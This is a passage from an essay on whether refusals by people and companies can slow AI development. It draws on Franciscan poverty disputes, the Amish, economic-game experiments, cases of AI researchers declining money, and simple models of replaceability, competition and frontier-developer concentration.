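In 1279 Nicholas III explained the distinction in much more detail in a bull (a formal papal document), translated into English in *Papal documents relating to Franciscan poverty* (Kilcullen and Scott, 1996). He listed five relations between a person and a thing: ownership, possession, usufruct (a right to use someone else's property and take what it yields), the right of using, and "simple use of fact". People can live without the first four but not the last, since everyone has to eat. A friar could therefore eat his bread without any legal right to it. The pope and the Roman Church owned the books and other movable goods that friars used, unless a donor had kept the ownership.

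By the same reasoning, the friars had to refuse a vineyard left for them to cultivate, but they could benefit from one left for somebody else to sell, with the proceeds going to their needs. Money that a donor set aside for them remained his until somebody spent it. Nicholas also allowed friars extra tunics with permission, and he excused those busy with study or worship from the manual labour that Francis had wanted all of them to do. He argued that friars needed books because preaching requires knowledge, and knowledge requires study.

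John XXII, who became pope in 1316, disliked the arrangement. In 1322 he gave up papal ownership of most of the friars' goods, arguing that using things that are consumed, such as food, is not really different from owning them. He also claimed that the friars were more anxious about material goods than members of orders that held property in common. When Bonagratia of Bergamo protested for the order, John imprisoned him for nearly a year but agreed to keep the churches, books and liturgical equipment under papal ownership. The friars had justified their poverty as an imitation of Christ and the apostles, who they believed had owned nothing, individually or in common. On 12 November 1323, John declared in *Quum inter nonnullos* that it was heretical to insist on this belief.

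John had already used force to suppress the Spirituals, friars who rejected the papal relaxations of the Rule. *John XXII, Pope*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that the inquisition received twenty-five of them and burned four, while Robson's chronology lists five friars executed at Marseilles in 1318. The ruling of 1323 did not end the dispute either. According to *John XXII and the Michaelists*, the argument moved on to the limits of papal authority. Michael of Cesena, the head of the order, fled from the papal court in 1328, and John removed him from office.

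### Can renunciation survive in an institution?

A determinist could use this history as a small-scale example of the whole argument. Francis gave up everything, and within a century his followers had libraries, large churches and lawyers. This looks like selection, because the friars who accepted property arrangements could study, preach and fill high office, while the strictest ones stayed marginal.

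The history doesn't fit the economic version very well, though. The friars loosened the Rule because they wanted to preach to a great many people and goods helped them do it, not because a competitor was undercutting them or, for the most part, because they wanted to be rich. Francis could walk into a village with one tunic, but an order with houses across Europe had sick men to look after and novices to teach. The pressure to do good on a large scale may be harder for an institution to resist than greed, because its members have no reason to feel ashamed of it.

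The strict friars disappeared partly because popes imprisoned some of them and inquisitors burned others. If a government punishes people for refusing a gain, their disappearance is evidence of the government's power, not evidence that refusal cannot last.

Strict poverty kept returning among the Franciscans because new people kept choosing it, even though each generation also found reasons to soften it. A community of strict observance began at Brugliano in 1334 and broke up, but another friar got permission to settle there in 1367, and the Observant movement followed. By 1446 the movement had grown enough for its leader north of the Alps to be allowed sixteen new friaries. Franciscans still use the Rule of 1223.

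Francis also had some effect on economic life. Robson credits the friars' sermons against usury and their social influence with the creation of the *monte di pietà*, a charity that lent money at low interest, in several Italian cities in the later fifteenth century. It gave poor borrowers an alternative to moneylenders, but commerce and banking continued to grow. This is about what we would expect from Keller's modest claim.

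### The Amish

The Amish have kept their rules more successfully. They belong to small congregations, usually of a few dozen families. Each congregation has its own code of conduct, the *Ordnung*, which members reaffirm twice a year before communion. People join by baptism as young adults, after they have had a chance to see some of life outside. Friends and relatives may shun a baptised member who breaks the rules and won't repent.

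They accept some modern technology. Members consider what a device would do to the family and the congregation, and sometimes they let people try it for a while before deciding. Many congregations allow members to ride in a car but not to own one, because a family with a car can easily live and work far from its neighbours. Many keep the telephone in a shed outside the house. Some farmers use an engine to run machinery in the barn but plough with horses.

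Amish people who ride in cars that others own are relying on a distinction much like Nicholas III's between use and ownership. But the Amish version has a practical effect, because people who have to hire a driver travel less. Nicholas gave ownership of the friars' books to the Roman Church, but the friars went on reading them. The Amish also make their decisions locally, among people who will live with the results and can see whether their neighbours are complying. The Franciscans had a single Rule for an international order, and a pope could reinterpret it for all of them.

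There were roughly 5,000 Amish in 1900, and there are now around 400,000, nearly all of them in North America. Their population has doubled about every twenty years because they have large families and most of the children decide to stay. So competition doesn't always shrink groups that forgo material gains. A company that refuses to use the best machines may lose its customers, but a religious community can lose income and still grow if it raises enough children who want to belong to it.

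The survival of the Amish also depends on the country around them. Keller notes that in a feudal age less efficient societies would have been conquered. The United States defends the Amish with an army that uses technologies they avoid. They also sell furniture and food to people with cars, and they can go to a modern hospital. A whole country that gave up advanced AI could not count on a friendly neighbour to protect it. Barnett and colleagues can therefore accept the Amish as an exception and still expect governments to behave differently.

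The Amish also decide only what they themselves adopt. They have never tried to stop other people from inventing anything, and Ford went on making cars. Their example is good evidence that a community can live without a technology that surrounds it. But preventing anyone from developing full automation would require the companies and governments able to develop it to refuse, and they have the most to gain from it.

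## How often do people turn down money, and why?

Hardly anyone gives away a fortune as Francis of Assisi did, but people often pass up smaller gains. They tip in restaurants they will never visit again, and they take jobs that pay less than others they could get. Economists have measured this behaviour in experiments where the person giving something up gets nothing material in return. The evidence about people who build AI is limited to a few individual cases.

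### Splitting money with a stranger

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player money and lets her decide how much to pass to a second player, who has no say. They play once and don't learn each other's names. A player who cared only about money would keep it all, and among students that is the most common choice. Even so, *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that the average gift is usually between 20% and 30% of the money. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of more than a hundred published experiments put the average at about 28%. Over a third of players gave nothing, and roughly one in twenty gave everything.

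Some of this generosity depends on what else the giver could do. In a few experiments the dictator could also take money from the other player. Engel reported that this option made no significant difference. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed his data in 2014 and confirmed his other results, but found that people give significantly less, by a large margin, when they could have taken. If a gift simply reflected how much the giver cares about the other person, the option to take should not change it, since nobody has to use that option. Some players apparently give because giving nothing would be the meanest choice available, and giving nothing looks more respectable when they could have taken money instead.

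In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with a second player. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything, so a responder who rejects an offer is turning down money. Students offer 40% to 45% of the sum on average, and responders reject offers of 20% about half the time.

Nearly all the early subjects were students, so Henrich and colleagues took the game to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. There, 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for the local equivalent of at least a day's wages. The smallest possible offer, which is what proposers should make if everyone cares only about money, was not common in any of the societies. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Quichua of Ecuador and the Machiguenga of Peru to 57% in Lamalera, an Indonesian village where men hunt whales together.

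But a proposer can make a generous offer just because they fear a lower one would be rejected. To check this, Henrich and colleagues used the actual rejections in each society to estimate which offer would have earned a proposer the most. The average offer was higher than that in every society where they could make the estimate. Caution may still explain part of the gap, because a proposer who dislikes risk will offer more than the estimated amount.

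Responders varied even more than proposers. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all seventy offers, although nearly half were for 30% or less. The Hadza of Tanzania rejected nine of the twenty-one offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea also turned down offers of more than half, which fits a culture where accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt. In about half the societies, responders behaved much as a purely selfish person would.

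People have no fixed rate of turning down money; it depends on what they are used to. Henrich and colleagues studied fifteen societies and found that those that traded more in markets tended to play more generously in economic games, as did those whose livelihoods depended more on cooperation. That is too few societies to establish the cause, but the result gives little support to the idea, which a determinist might hold, that living in a market economy teaches people to take whatever money they can.

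### Larger stakes and repeated games

Henrich and colleagues thought earlier experiments had largely answered the objection that people are generous in the laboratory only because little money is at stake. In some of the experiments they cite, raising the stakes to as much as three months' income did not substantially change the results of the ultimatum game. In others, Americans still rejected offers of about $80 out of $400.

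Later evidence is less reassuring. In the earlier experiments, proposers seldom made very low offers when a lot of money was at stake, so responders had few to reject. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), by Steffen Andersen and colleagues, describes an experiment in villages in north-east India whose design produced many low offers and which used much larger sums than earlier studies had. As the stakes rose, responders became less likely to reject offers of the same percentage, and at the highest stakes they rejected almost none.

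These findings are compatible. A responder who rejects an offer of 20% of $400 gives up $80 to punish someone for treating her unfairly. Many people will do that, but far fewer will give up several months' wages. Predictions about AI depend on how fast refusals decline as the sum increases, and nobody has run an experiment with sums like those that AI companies offer.

People also become less generous when a game is repeated. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of her money to put into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund by half and divides it equally among the members, whether or not they contributed. In a group of four, each dollar contributed becomes $1.50, and each member gets 37.5 cents of it. The contributor therefore loses 62.5 cents, while the group as a whole gains 50. If all four put in $10, each ends up with $15, but any one of them could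 do better by keeping her money while the others contribute.

Students who play once contribute between 40% and 60% on average, and most of them put in either everything or nothing. When the same people play repeatedly, contributions fall towards zero, and most players end up contributing nothing. The usual explanation is that many people will contribute as long as others do, and stop when they notice that some don't. Contributions hold up much better in versions where players can spend their own money to fine those who don't contribute.

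Holding back a profitable technology is more like a public goods game than a gift. The person who holds back bears the whole loss, everyone shares any benefit, and the person is tempted again every year. One generous act is therefore weak evidence that someone will still hold back after watching others profit for ten rounds.

The games also don't test the motive that matters most here, reluctance to do well-paid work that might harm third parties. A dictator only decides how much to give a stranger, and a responder whether to punish an unfair proposer. Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber came closer to testing that reluctance in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work*, which combined laboratory experiments with surveys and labour-market data. They found that many people avoid work they consider immoral, so employers pay more for it, and that the people who take it tend to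 be those who mind least.

This supports both sides of the argument. Conscience measurably raises the cost of staffing some jobs, but employers still fill them, with people who have fewer scruples than average.

### When payment makes people less willing

Well-known evidence goes against even the modest claim that more people will do something if the pay goes up. The example of Francis did not rule out that claim, and a determinist could accept all these results and still make it.

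In 1970 the social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors undermines their sense of civic duty. According to *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997), the economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow discussed the idea but assumed that payment adds to the effect of altruism without weakening it. Economists therefore generally predicted that a higher price would bring in more blood.

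Suppose that a person will take on a burden if

*d* + *p* ≥ *c*,

where *c* is what the burden costs her, *d* is the strength of her sense of duty, measured in money, and *p* is the payment. If *d* stays the same whatever the payment, a higher *p* can only make her more willing. If an offer of payment makes *d* fall, and *d* falls by more than *p*, she becomes less willing. Economists call this crowding out.

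Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community, then asked again with compensation on offer. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that acceptance fell from 50.8% without payment to 24.6% with it in a survey of 305 residents, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in a second survey, of 206 residents.

A selfish person might also react this way if she took the offer of money as a sign that the site was more dangerous than she had thought. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked respondents about this, and few saw a link between the compensation and the risk. Still, nobody in the survey had to turn down an actual payment, which is harder than rejecting a hypothetical one.

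### The day-care centres in Haifa

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed real behaviour at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four, and when parents came late a teacher had to stay with the children. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. These centres removed the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

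The average number of late arrivals per centre each week, worked out from the published figures, was:

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled during the fine and did not come down when the fine ended. The final figure is higher than the one before it mainly because the earlier figure includes the first weeks of the fine, when lateness was still rising.

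The popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Babysitters in Haifa charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so the fine was about what a babysitter would have charged for the same time.

Gneezy and Rustichini themselves offer another explanation, which doesn't involve guilt. The contract didn't say what would happen to parents who came late, so a parent might have worried that the owner would eventually do something drastic, such as exclude the child. Suppose some owners are strict and would do this, while others are mild and would never go beyond a small fine, and parents can't tell which kind theirs is. At first they are seldom late, in case she is strict. When she announces a small fine, they conclude that she is mild and that 10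 shekels is the worst that can happen. They test this over the next few weeks, find that nothing else happens, and come late more often. They keep coming late after she removes the fine, because they still know she is mild.

If that is right, the Haifa parents were following their material interests all along, with better information after the fine than before, and the study is much weaker evidence for moral motives than its reputation suggests. Most parents also came on time throughout, even when being late cost very little. The six centres had about 34 children each, so late arrivals rose from about one pick-up in twenty to one in nine after the fine.

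Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) ran a survey experiment in which people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks responded to written scenarios modelled on the day-care centres. The fines worked as deterrents. Respondents showed very little sign of losing their social motives, and they returned to their original behaviour when the fine ended. Metcalf and colleagues point out that a survey is not a field experiment. People may say that a fine would make them punctual and then arrive late anyway. But a result cited more than 2,000 times ought to be easier to reproduce, and the same doubt about surveys applies to the Swiss study, which supports crowding out.

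Crowding out probably happens in some settings, but it gives limited help to anyone who hopes that people will refuse to build AI, because a large enough payment can overcome it. In the inequality above, an offer of money can at worst reduce *d* to zero, and the person then accepts as soon as *p* is at least *c*. Gneezy and Rustichini say about their own study that presumably no parent would come late if the fine were very large. Payments are likely to backfire when they are small, and AI companies offer large ones.

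The effect could matter more for regulation. If some developers hold back a product because they think releasing it would be wrong, a modest fine might lead them to see its release as something they can pay for. A government that wants to prevent the release would do better with a large penalty or a ban.

### Scientists who accept lower pay

Job choices involve far more money than any of these experiments, and people often choose a job that pays less. But it is hard to show that they are giving up pay, because the best candidates tend to get offers that are better in every way. Comparing different people's jobs can therefore make it look as though interesting jobs also pay more.

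In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates who had received several job offers. He compared the offers made to the same person, so that differences in ability between scientists wouldn't affect the results. Employers who let researchers pursue and publish their own science offered lower salaries. The scientists who accepted those offers were in effect giving up salary for the freedom to do their own research.

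This sacrifice is much larger than giving a stranger a few dollars, and the scientist makes it every month. It is also common, at least in science, where people don't consider it especially virtuous to choose a university over a drug company. A theory that people take the highest salary would fail to predict many of these careers.

But Stern's scientists gave up money to do work they wanted to do, and building powerful AI can be that kind of work too. It is one of the most interesting technical problems in the world, and some who work on it believe they are curing diseases or making a dangerous technology safer. If many researchers would accept less pay for work like that, a company could cut its salaries and still fill its laboratory. So non-material motives are common, but some of them speed AI up rather than slow it down, as they may have done in OpenAI's early years as a nonprofit.

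### Refusals by people who build AI

Daniel Kokotajlo is the clearest case of someone in the AI industry who was ready to lose a lot of money. He worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. At the time, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although by his own account the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth.

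In the end he did not lose the money. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity and released former employees from the agreements. He was still sincere in refusing, because he expected to lose the money at the time. His refusal also helped free him and other former employees to speak about the company. There is no sign that it changed which models OpenAI trained. OpenAI could let him speak freely with little effect on its research.

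NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic before his equity vested. Promised shares vest, or become the employee's to keep, usually after the employee has stayed for a set time. By leaving early, Coxon gave up money he would have earned by continuing to do the work, which makes his case a purer refusal than Kokotajlo's dispute over vested shares. It was also more final, because a company can decide not to confiscate vested shares but has little reason to give unvested ones to someone who has left. It is too soon to know whether his departure changed anything that Anthropic builds, and he may not have expected it to.

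A refusal can also be an early stage of a negotiation. Drago describes an unnamed researcher who turned down a billion dollars from Meta and reportedly accepted after Meta added another $500 million. The account is second-hand, so both figures are uncertain. If it is roughly right, anyone who heard only about the first answer would have thought that money couldn't change his mind. He may have had good reasons for refusing that the second offer addressed, or he may simply have wanted more money. Until someone makes a higher offer, an observer can't tell whether a person is refusing on principle or would accept a larger sum.

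Drago uses the story to argue that AI depends on a very small number of people, because no company would pay so much in a field with plenty of talent. That is a fair inference, and it suggests that refusals could matter. But scarcity also gives companies a reason to keep raising their offers. A researcher whose refusal would really hurt a company will face far more temptation than Stern's biologists did, or than a student deciding whether to give away three dollars.

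Nobody knows how common such refusals are, and the few well-known cases can't be used to estimate a rate. Journalists report it when someone resigns from a famous company or rejects a fortune, because that is unusual, but they don't report the thousands of engineers who accept ordinary offers. They also miss people who refuse quietly. Someone who decides at twenty-two, for moral reasons, not to apply to an AI company gives up a lot of money over her career, but she never has an offer to reject, so her decision isn't counted.

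### Giving the money away afterwards

Several founders of AI companies have promised to give away most of their money. In 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give most of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth.

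These promises could do an enormous amount of good, but they involve giving up less than Francis did. He gave up his wealth and the way of life that produced it, while a founder who gives away 80% of $10 billion still has $2 billion and still runs the company. Pledging money to charity doesn't require a founder to give up power or competitive advantage. Founders can also change their minds before they give the money away. The Giving Pledge is a moral commitment and isn't legally enforceable.

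A pledge to give money away could even strengthen the motive to build AI. Someone who would rather give money away than keep it, and who doesn't object to the work, has good reason to earn as much as possible first. A founder who sincerely wants to spend billions on curing malaria has a better reason to win the AI race than one who wants to spend the money on herself, and she may find it harder to stop, because stopping would seem to mean more deaths.

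Donating pay and turning down a job both show that a person cares about something besides money, but only turning down the job directly reduces the work that goes into AI. An engineer who gives half her salary to charity still writes the same code. If she turns down the job, the company has to find another engineer, who may cost more, be less able or take months to hire. Her refusal has little effect if the company can replace her within days.

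## When do a few refusals change what gets built?

The effect of an engineer turning down a job at an AI company depends mostly on what other people do. Someone else may take the job, or a competitor may do the same work a few months later. Some simple models help separate the cases where a refusal matters from those where it doesn't. Their numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the AI industry.

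### Replacing an engineer

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else does the work that a refuser leaves undone. In a labour market, it depends on how people and companies respond to pay. When engineers withdraw, companies compete for the remaining engineers and salaries go up. Higher salaries bring in people from other fields, who do part of the missing work. Companies also hire fewer engineers at the higher salaries, and only this reduces the total amount of work.

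Economists measure these responses with elasticities. Let e_s be the percentage by which people offer more work when pay rises by 1%, and e_d the percentage by which companies want less of it. Suppose an industry employs L engineers and a small number x of them withdraw. Pay rises by some fraction g, until newcomers and cuts in hiring together account for everyone who left:

x = e_s·g·L + e_d·g·L

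The newcomers number e_s·g·L, so the industry ends up smaller by e_d·g·L. Dividing that by x gives the fall in total work for each unit of work withdrawn:

e_d / (e_d + e_s)

Suppose 100 engineers leave an industry of 10,000, and the elasticity of demand for engineers (e_d) is 0.5. If the elasticity of supply (e_s) is 2, pay rises by 0.4% and attracts 80 newcomers, so the industry ends up with 20 fewer engineers, or 0.2 for each one who left. If e_s is 0.2, pay rises by 1.4% but attracts 29 newcomers, and the industry loses 71 engineers, or 0.71 per departure.

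Refusals therefore matter more in occupations that few people can enter quickly. They also matter more in the short run, because higher pay leads students to train for the work, which makes e_s much larger some years later. The same formula applies to investors. Someone who sells shares in an AI company for moral reasons will usually find a buyer within seconds, at almost the same price.

The formula treats all engineers as alike, but the research on immoral work described earlier found that the people who take such jobs tend to be those who mind least. If the most scrupulous engineers leave an AI company and less scrupulous ones replace them, the company may build almost as much as before, but less carefully. Some people use this as an argument for staying. But an engineer who joins a company to make it safer also mostly displaces someone else, so her effect depends on what she does differently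 from the person who would have had her job.

### One builder is enough

A company that refuses to build something can have a much larger effect than one of its engineers, but it has competitors. Suppose N companies could build a technology, and each independently refuses with probability r. All of them refuse with probability r^N, so the chance that at least one builds it is

1 − r^N.

| Number of capable builders | Each refuses with probability 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
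|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 99.5% | 39% |

A refusal rate of nine in ten would be extraordinary. In dictator games, where the stakes are a few dollars, only about one player in twenty gives everything away. Yet if each of fifty capable builders had a 90% chance of refusing, someone would still almost certainly build the technology. To bring the chance of it being built below one half, each of the fifty would have to refuse with a probability of at least 98.6%. With three builders, 79.4% is enough.

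So equally conscientious people can stop a technology in one industry and make no visible difference in another. The example of Francis of Assisi settles little, mainly because it shows only that r is above zero, and the outcome also depends on N.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that companies decide independently, and in practice they watch each other. One company's refusal may persuade others by drawing attention to a danger or by making refusal respectable. If the first of three companies refuses with probability 0.9, the second refuses with probability 0.95 after seeing the first refuse, and the third refuses with probability 0.99 after seeing both refuse, the chance that at least one builds is 15%. It would be 27% if each refused independently with probability 0.9. In the extreme case where every company copies the first, the chance is 10% however many companies there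 are.

Opportunism has the opposite effect, because when two companies refuse, the third could have the whole market. If that prospect cuts the third company's probability of refusing to 0.5, the chance that somebody builds rises to about 60%. Companies are more likely to imitate a refusal when it is based on a danger they would all share, and more likely to take advantage of it when it is based on a scruple they find eccentric.

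In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) wrote that economists had usually assumed the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. He named two other rules that sometimes apply. Under the best-shot rule, the amount is the largest single contribution, as when a community needs one prize and anyone's effort might win it. Under the weakest-link rule, it is the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain.

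Invention follows the best-shot rule, since the world has a technology once the most successful builder has it. Restraint therefore follows the weakest-link rule, because the world gets only as much restraint as the least restrained builder provides. But Hirshleifer found that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than they undersupply ordinary public goods. For example, someone who looks after one stretch of a sea wall can't leave the work to her neighbours, because her own land floods if her stretch fails. He used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on everybody doing their duty.

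A company that believes all its competitors will hold back is in a similar position, because its own decision then determines whether the technology gets built. But Hirshleifer's result helps only if the company wants the technology to stay unbuilt. If it would gain from building it, knowing that its decision is decisive gives it no reason to refuse.

### Builders who mean well

All of this can happen without greed. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of people who all care only about the common good. Any one of them can take some action that affects everybody, and each acts if they estimate its value to be positive. Because the estimates contain random errors, the most optimistic person decides what happens, and that person is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group.

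Suppose the action's true value, V, is −1, so the action is harmful. If people's errors in estimating V follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action beneficial. The chance that at least one of N people acts is 1 − 0.84^N, which is about 50% for four people and 58% for five. This is the same formula as before, except that each person's choice now depends on honest judgment instead of conscience.

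Even a conscientious person may stop refusing when his estimate of a threat changes, as Joseph Rotblat did. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction and produce an enormous explosion, and he resolved to tell nobody. He correctly assumed that other physicists were doing similar experiments, and some of them may have kept quiet for the same reason. After war broke out, Rotblat decided that the Germans might be working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

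Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become more reluctant to act alone. In one version of their model, if two people could act, each should do so only if her estimate is above 0.54. If four could, the threshold rises to 1. They also note the reverse problem. If something requires everyone's cooperation, one overly pessimistic person can block it, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with a veto.

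*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the recommendation to conform, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support it. Dissenters acting alone have done a lot of good. That is a fair objection to a general rule of conformity, but a group of fifty is still more likely than a group of three to contain someone who will act alone, whether that person does good or harm.

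Another assumption of the model is that an action has the same value whoever takes it. Many people who build AI would deny this, since they think the world will be safer if they get there before somebody more reckless. They can't all be right if every builder considers itself the responsible one, but the belief still lowers r because it gives even a frightened builder a reason to go ahead.

### How long a refusal lasts

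Refusals that don't prevent a technology may still postpone it. Suppose a builder's chance of succeeding in any given month stays the same however long it has been trying. If it needs m years on average, the chance that it still hasn't succeeded after t years is exp(−t/m). With n such builders working independently, the chance that none has succeeded is exp(−nt/m), so the first success arrives after m/n years on average.

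If four builders would each take eight years on average to develop a technology, the average wait for the first success would be two years. If two of them withdrew, it would be four years. With a hundred builders who would each take two hundred years on average, the average wait would also be two years, but two withdrawals would add only fifteen days. An outsider who knew only the average wait could not tell these industries apart, and so could not tell how long two refusals would delay the technology.

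The effect also depends on which builder withdraws. If a leader needs four years on average and three smaller builders need twelve each, together they again take two years on average. That wait grows by about five months if one of the smaller builders quits, but doubles to four years if the leader does.

These figures may overstate how much refusals delay development. When a company stops building, others can use its engineers and computers. If the two remaining builders in the first example absorbed all of them and each worked twice as fast, the wait would go back to two years. The delay therefore depends on how easily competitors can take over what a refuser gives up. Builders may also be following each other closely along the same path. If the second company is always six months behind and can continue without the leader, the leader's withdrawal delays development by six months at most.

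On the other hand, followers often can't keep up the same speed without the leader. They copy the leader's methods, hire its staff and learn from its failures. A leader that stops publishing and releasing products may therefore slow down companies that don't intend to refuse anything.

### Does competition remove the refusers?

This leaves out what happens to the refusers afterwards. Barnett and colleagues expect competition to shrink companies that forgo gains, and economists have argued along these lines for decades. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) proposed that economists could explain markets without assuming that anyone maximises profits. Companies that lose money disappear, whatever their owners intended, which leaves the profitable ones. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random, when only one road has petrol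 stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and they seem to have chosen it wisely.

Gary Becker made a related argument about households in 1962. Suppose a shopper divides $10 between bread and fruit at random. On average she spends $5 on bread, which buys five loaves at $1 each but only two and a half at $2. She buys less bread when the price goes up because she can afford less. Becker wrote that the principle behind falling demand covers "a wide class of irrational behavior", in a passage quoted on the blog Fresh Economic Thinking. An AI laboratory full of idealists has a budget too, and it will probably buy more chips when chips get cheaper. According to Econlib, the economist Israel Kirzner replied that a market can't reach equilibrium if everyone passively accepts prices, so at least some people must act purposefully.

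Alchian's argument seriously threatens the hope that good motives will change the outcome, but he claimed only that survivors must do better than their actual competitors. He compared them to runners in a race, where the fastest wins "even if all the competitors loaf". *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) makes the same point about profits, that competition can't select a company that maximises them if none does. Selection therefore multiplies the effect of a defector only once there is one. In the earlier example with three builders and r at 0.9, there is a 73% chance that all three refuse, and then competition has no builder to favour unless a fourth company enters.

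Selection can also be slow. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and the one that forgoes some gains grows by 15% a year while the other grows by 20%. After ten years the slower company still has about 40% of their combined business, and after twenty years about 30%. But if the slower company grows by 50% a year while its rival triples each year, its share falls to 3% in five years. AI looks more like the faster case, at least while the industry is young.

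*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, a 2017 review of this research, describes simulations in which competing organisations took a very long time to reach a steady state. Weaker strategies often survived permanently if they had become established early. A cautious company that is already large may therefore last longer than a cautious newcomer.

Milton Friedman used Alchian's idea to defend the assumption that companies maximise profits. Sidney Winter examined that defence in his 1964 dissertation, using simple models of an evolving industry. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. An important one concerns where companies get their money. Friedman accepted that an unprofitable business could survive through "the addition of resources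 from outside".

Blume and Easley (2002) show in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* that if companies can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, then under reasonable conditions the profit maximisers drive out the others. When companies can also raise money from investors, their survival depends on what the investors believe. Investors who are wrong about a company may keep funding it indefinitely, and may even grow wealthier.

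Competition would ruin investors who keep making mistakes if people could trade claims on every possible future event and everyone were equally patient. Real markets are incomplete, meaning they don't offer all those claims, and Blume and Easley (2006) showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that selection for accurate beliefs can fail in such markets. For example, optimists may bid up the price of an asset so far that better-informed investors prefer to spend their money now. The better-informed investors then save less and gradually lose their share of the wealth.

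This matters a lot for AI because its developers have relied heavily on outside money. OpenAI started with donations, and AI companies can spend more than they earn for years if investors are willing. A cautious company could survive this way if enough investors believed in caution or thought it would eventually be profitable. But investors can also sustain a reckless company that loses money on every product, and they have more reason to do so if they think one company will end up with the whole market.

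When there are few competitors, selection may not favour companies that maximise profits. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, considers companies with market power, where each one's behaviour noticeably affects the others. Such a company might give up $1 billion to cost each of its rivals $3 billion. It would be less likely to survive than if it had kept the money, but more likely to survive than its rivals. Schaffer calls this behaviour spiteful. Companies that don't maximise profits won't necessarily show restraint, however. Giving away a powerful AI model to undercut competitors could be an example of spiteful behaviour, and it would speed up AI development.

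Alchian's analogy of travellers who need petrol suggests a better hope for changing how AI develops. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, he wrote, some of the stranded travellers can start moving again, and a new pattern of traffic appears without anyone changing direction. Similarly, if a government made developers pay for the damage their products cause, careful companies would become more likely to survive, including those that had always been careful for moral reasons.

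### How concentrated is AI development?

Which of these cases AI resembles depends on how many organisations could build the most capable models and how easily others could replace them. *On Inevitability* counts only two frontier developers and says that only the United States and China are in the race. Recent test results give that low count some support. In early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with a score of 53. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

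But under the best-shot rule, the number of current leaders matters less than the number of companies that could take their place. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies also train large models. With r at 0.9, the chance that somebody builds is 19% for two developers, 47% for six and 72% for twelve. A forecast for next month should probably assume a number near two, and a forecast for the next three years should assume a much larger one.

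The cost of developing frontier AI limits how many organisations can take part. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a total of about $725 billion that year. That money pays for data centres that also serve customers and do ordinary computing, so it isn't the price of training a model. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would exceed a billion dollars by 2027. Few organisations can spend that much on a single training run, and fewer still can do it every year.

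However, only the newest capabilities cost this much. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study co-written by Tamay Besiroglu before he co-founded Mechanize, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, reaching the same performance would take one sixty-fourth of the computing power. A training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $16 million, even if chips got no cheaper, and hundreds of companies could afford it.

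Very few developers will be able to build the best model next year, but a great many will be able to build something equally capable a few years later, unless progress in methods slows or somebody restricts the chips.

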